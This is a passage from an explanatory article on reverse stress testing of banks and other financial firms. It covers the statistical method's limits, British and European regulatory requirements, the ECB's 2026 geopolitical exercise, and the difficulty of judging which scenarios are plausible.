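One of their examples is a basket of currencies, half of it in British pounds and the rest divided equally among four others. In the estimated scenario for a loss as large as the worst 5% of months, the pound falls 4.4% against the dollar, the Australian dollar 5.6%, the euro 4.1% and the Swiss franc 4.0%, while the yen rises 1.0%. The scenario includes a rise in the yen because the yen tended to rise in the months when the pound fell most. Someone inventing a disaster would probably leave that rise out, since it helps this portfolio.

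The data cover 143 months, so the worst 5% is only about seven months. In simulations with five market factors, the method's 95% confidence regions contained the true scenario only 25% to 31% of the time with ten bad periods, and 84% to 89% of the time with 50. The method also averages the bad months, so it would be useless for the fund that sold both puts and calls, whose bad months would average out to roughly no move.

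A greater difficulty is that L can't exceed the largest loss in the data, and a firm that has survived has no record of its own failure. Glasserman and colleagues suggest extrapolating from smaller losses. *Extreme value techniques for stress scenario selection under elliptical symmetry and beyond* (Zhou and Nolde, 2025) extends the method for the same reason. Extrapolation assumes that the largest losses come from the same direction as the moderate ones, an assumption that was false for the stronger franc borrowers.

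### From a British rule to European guidelines

After the financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) reviewed firms' stress testing. At many firms, the tests were less robust and had less influence on senior managers' decisions than the FSA wanted, according to Finance Train's *FSA Proposed Changes to Reverse Stress Testing*. In December 2009, the FSA introduced a reverse stress testing requirement and gave firms 12 months to prepare (Langton, 2009, *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement*).

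The rule in the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* covered banks, building societies, most insurers and large investment firms. Each had to identify events that would make its business plan unviable, assess how likely they were, and act if the risk of failure exceeded its own risk appetite. Senior managers had to approve the results at least once a year. The rule defined failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer do business, which may come well before it runs out of money.

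The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011) explained how to apply reverse stress testing. A scenario counted only if the firm would still fail after doing everything it currently could to save itself. Firms could rank scenarios by likelihood without estimating probabilities, and small firms could rely mainly on written descriptions. Firms could also consider scenarios in which they were too cautious and failed because they lost business to bolder competitors.

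The FSA said the results wouldn't directly raise a firm's capital requirement. This gives managers less reason to hide a weakness, but also less reason to look hard for one. The requirement to run reverse stress tests remained after the FSA was abolished in 2013, and the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2023) still applies it to banks.

Supervisors in the European Union were slower to require reverse stress tests. A peer review of the guidelines then in force found that only a few national authorities required them, and often only for recovery plans, which describe how a bank would save itself in a crisis. It also found that authorities paid far less attention to smaller banks. The EBA's *Final report on guidelines on institutions' stress testing* (2018) describes these findings and sets out new guidelines, which cover reverse stress testing in ordinary risk management and recovery planning.

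### The European Central Bank's 2026 exercise

On 31 July 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) published the results of a reverse stress test of 110 banks. According to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), each bank had to design a geopolitical scenario that would lower its capital ratio by at least three percentage points. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger loss. The ECB based the three-point minimum on the years in the previous 15 to 20 when EU banking systems lost capital, in which the median fall was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. Banks couldn't assume any new government support, such as the aid that kept defaults low in 2020.

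The scenarios varied widely. Common triggers included wars, trade and energy disruptions, sanctions and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks named a Middle East conflict, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Most banks' accounts of how these events would cause losses made economic sense, but the ECB found several weaknesses.

Some banks projected heavy capital losses but little strain on their cash. The median bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which compares easily sold assets with the cash that could leave in a 30-day crisis, fell only from 186% to 163%, well above the 100% minimum. Banco Popular and Silicon Valley Bank showed how quickly depositors can leave once they doubt a bank's solvency.

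Many rescue plans also relied on the same actions. 59% of banks planned to cut or suspend dividends, 40% planned to sell assets and 22% planned to raise new capital. A bank could probably sell loans at a reasonable price if it were the only seller, but not if dozens of others were selling too.

Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the three-point loss. The ECB notes that if a bank needs an implausibly severe scenario, it may be safe, or its models may not respond enough to a crisis. In the linear example, suppose the bank's model underestimates both sensitivities by half, so that a = (1, 0.5). The likeliest scenario for a $7 million loss becomes (5, 4) instead of (2.5, 2), and the apparent chance of losing that much drops from about 1 in 245 to about 1 in 16 million. A reverse stress test can help supervisors spot such a model because the resulting scenario looks implausibly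 severe.

Investors can learn less from the exercise because the ECB published the severity of each bank's scenario without naming the bank, whereas the 2011 European test disclosed each bank's lending to each government. The exercise shows how geopolitical events could hurt banks, but it didn't require them to find out what would make them fail. A bank that started with a capital ratio of 15% would still have 12% after the targeted fall, well short of failure.

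### Who decides what is plausible

A reverse stress test doesn't require anyone to choose a scenario in advance, but someone still has to judge which scenarios are plausible, usually with a model fitted to past data. In Breuer and colleagues' largest search, the worst case for franc loans was a fall in the euro from an expected 1.53 francs to 1.19, or 5.74 standard deviations. Under a bell curve, the yearly chance of a fall that large is about 1 in 200 million. In August 2011, less than two years after the paper appeared, the euro briefly fell to almost one franc, down about a quarter from a year earlier. Breuer and colleagues had found the right danger, but a manager who trusted the figure of 5.74 standard deviations would have dismissed it.

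Glasserman and colleagues describe a similar failure in a ranking of financial firms by how far their shares fell on the market's worst days. With data from June 2006 to June 2007, the insurer AIG came 100th, although it needed a huge rescue in 2008.

Firms can also satisfy the requirement without learning much. A bank could choose nuclear war as its scenario, conclude that no one could prepare for it, and change nothing. The FSA tried to prevent this by asking for plausible scenarios, and it could order a firm to reduce its risk. But the firm estimated the likelihood of each scenario and set the risk appetite that determined whether it had to act. The FSA didn't require firms to record scenarios they had rejected as too unlikely, so a supervisor might never see one that a firm had wrongly rejected.

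There is little published evidence that reverse stress tests change what firms do. The EBA's peer review examined whether supervisors required the tests, and the ECB's report mainly assesses the quality of banks' models and plans. The ECB doesn't report that any bank reduced an exposure because of the exercise. It will raise individual weaknesses with the banks, and poor risk management could increase a bank's binding capital requirement, but the results won't affect the additional capital that the ECB recommends after ordinary stress tests. Better evidence would come from comparing banks that identified the exposures behind their own failure scenarios with similar banks that hadn't, and checking whether the first group later reduced those exposures more.
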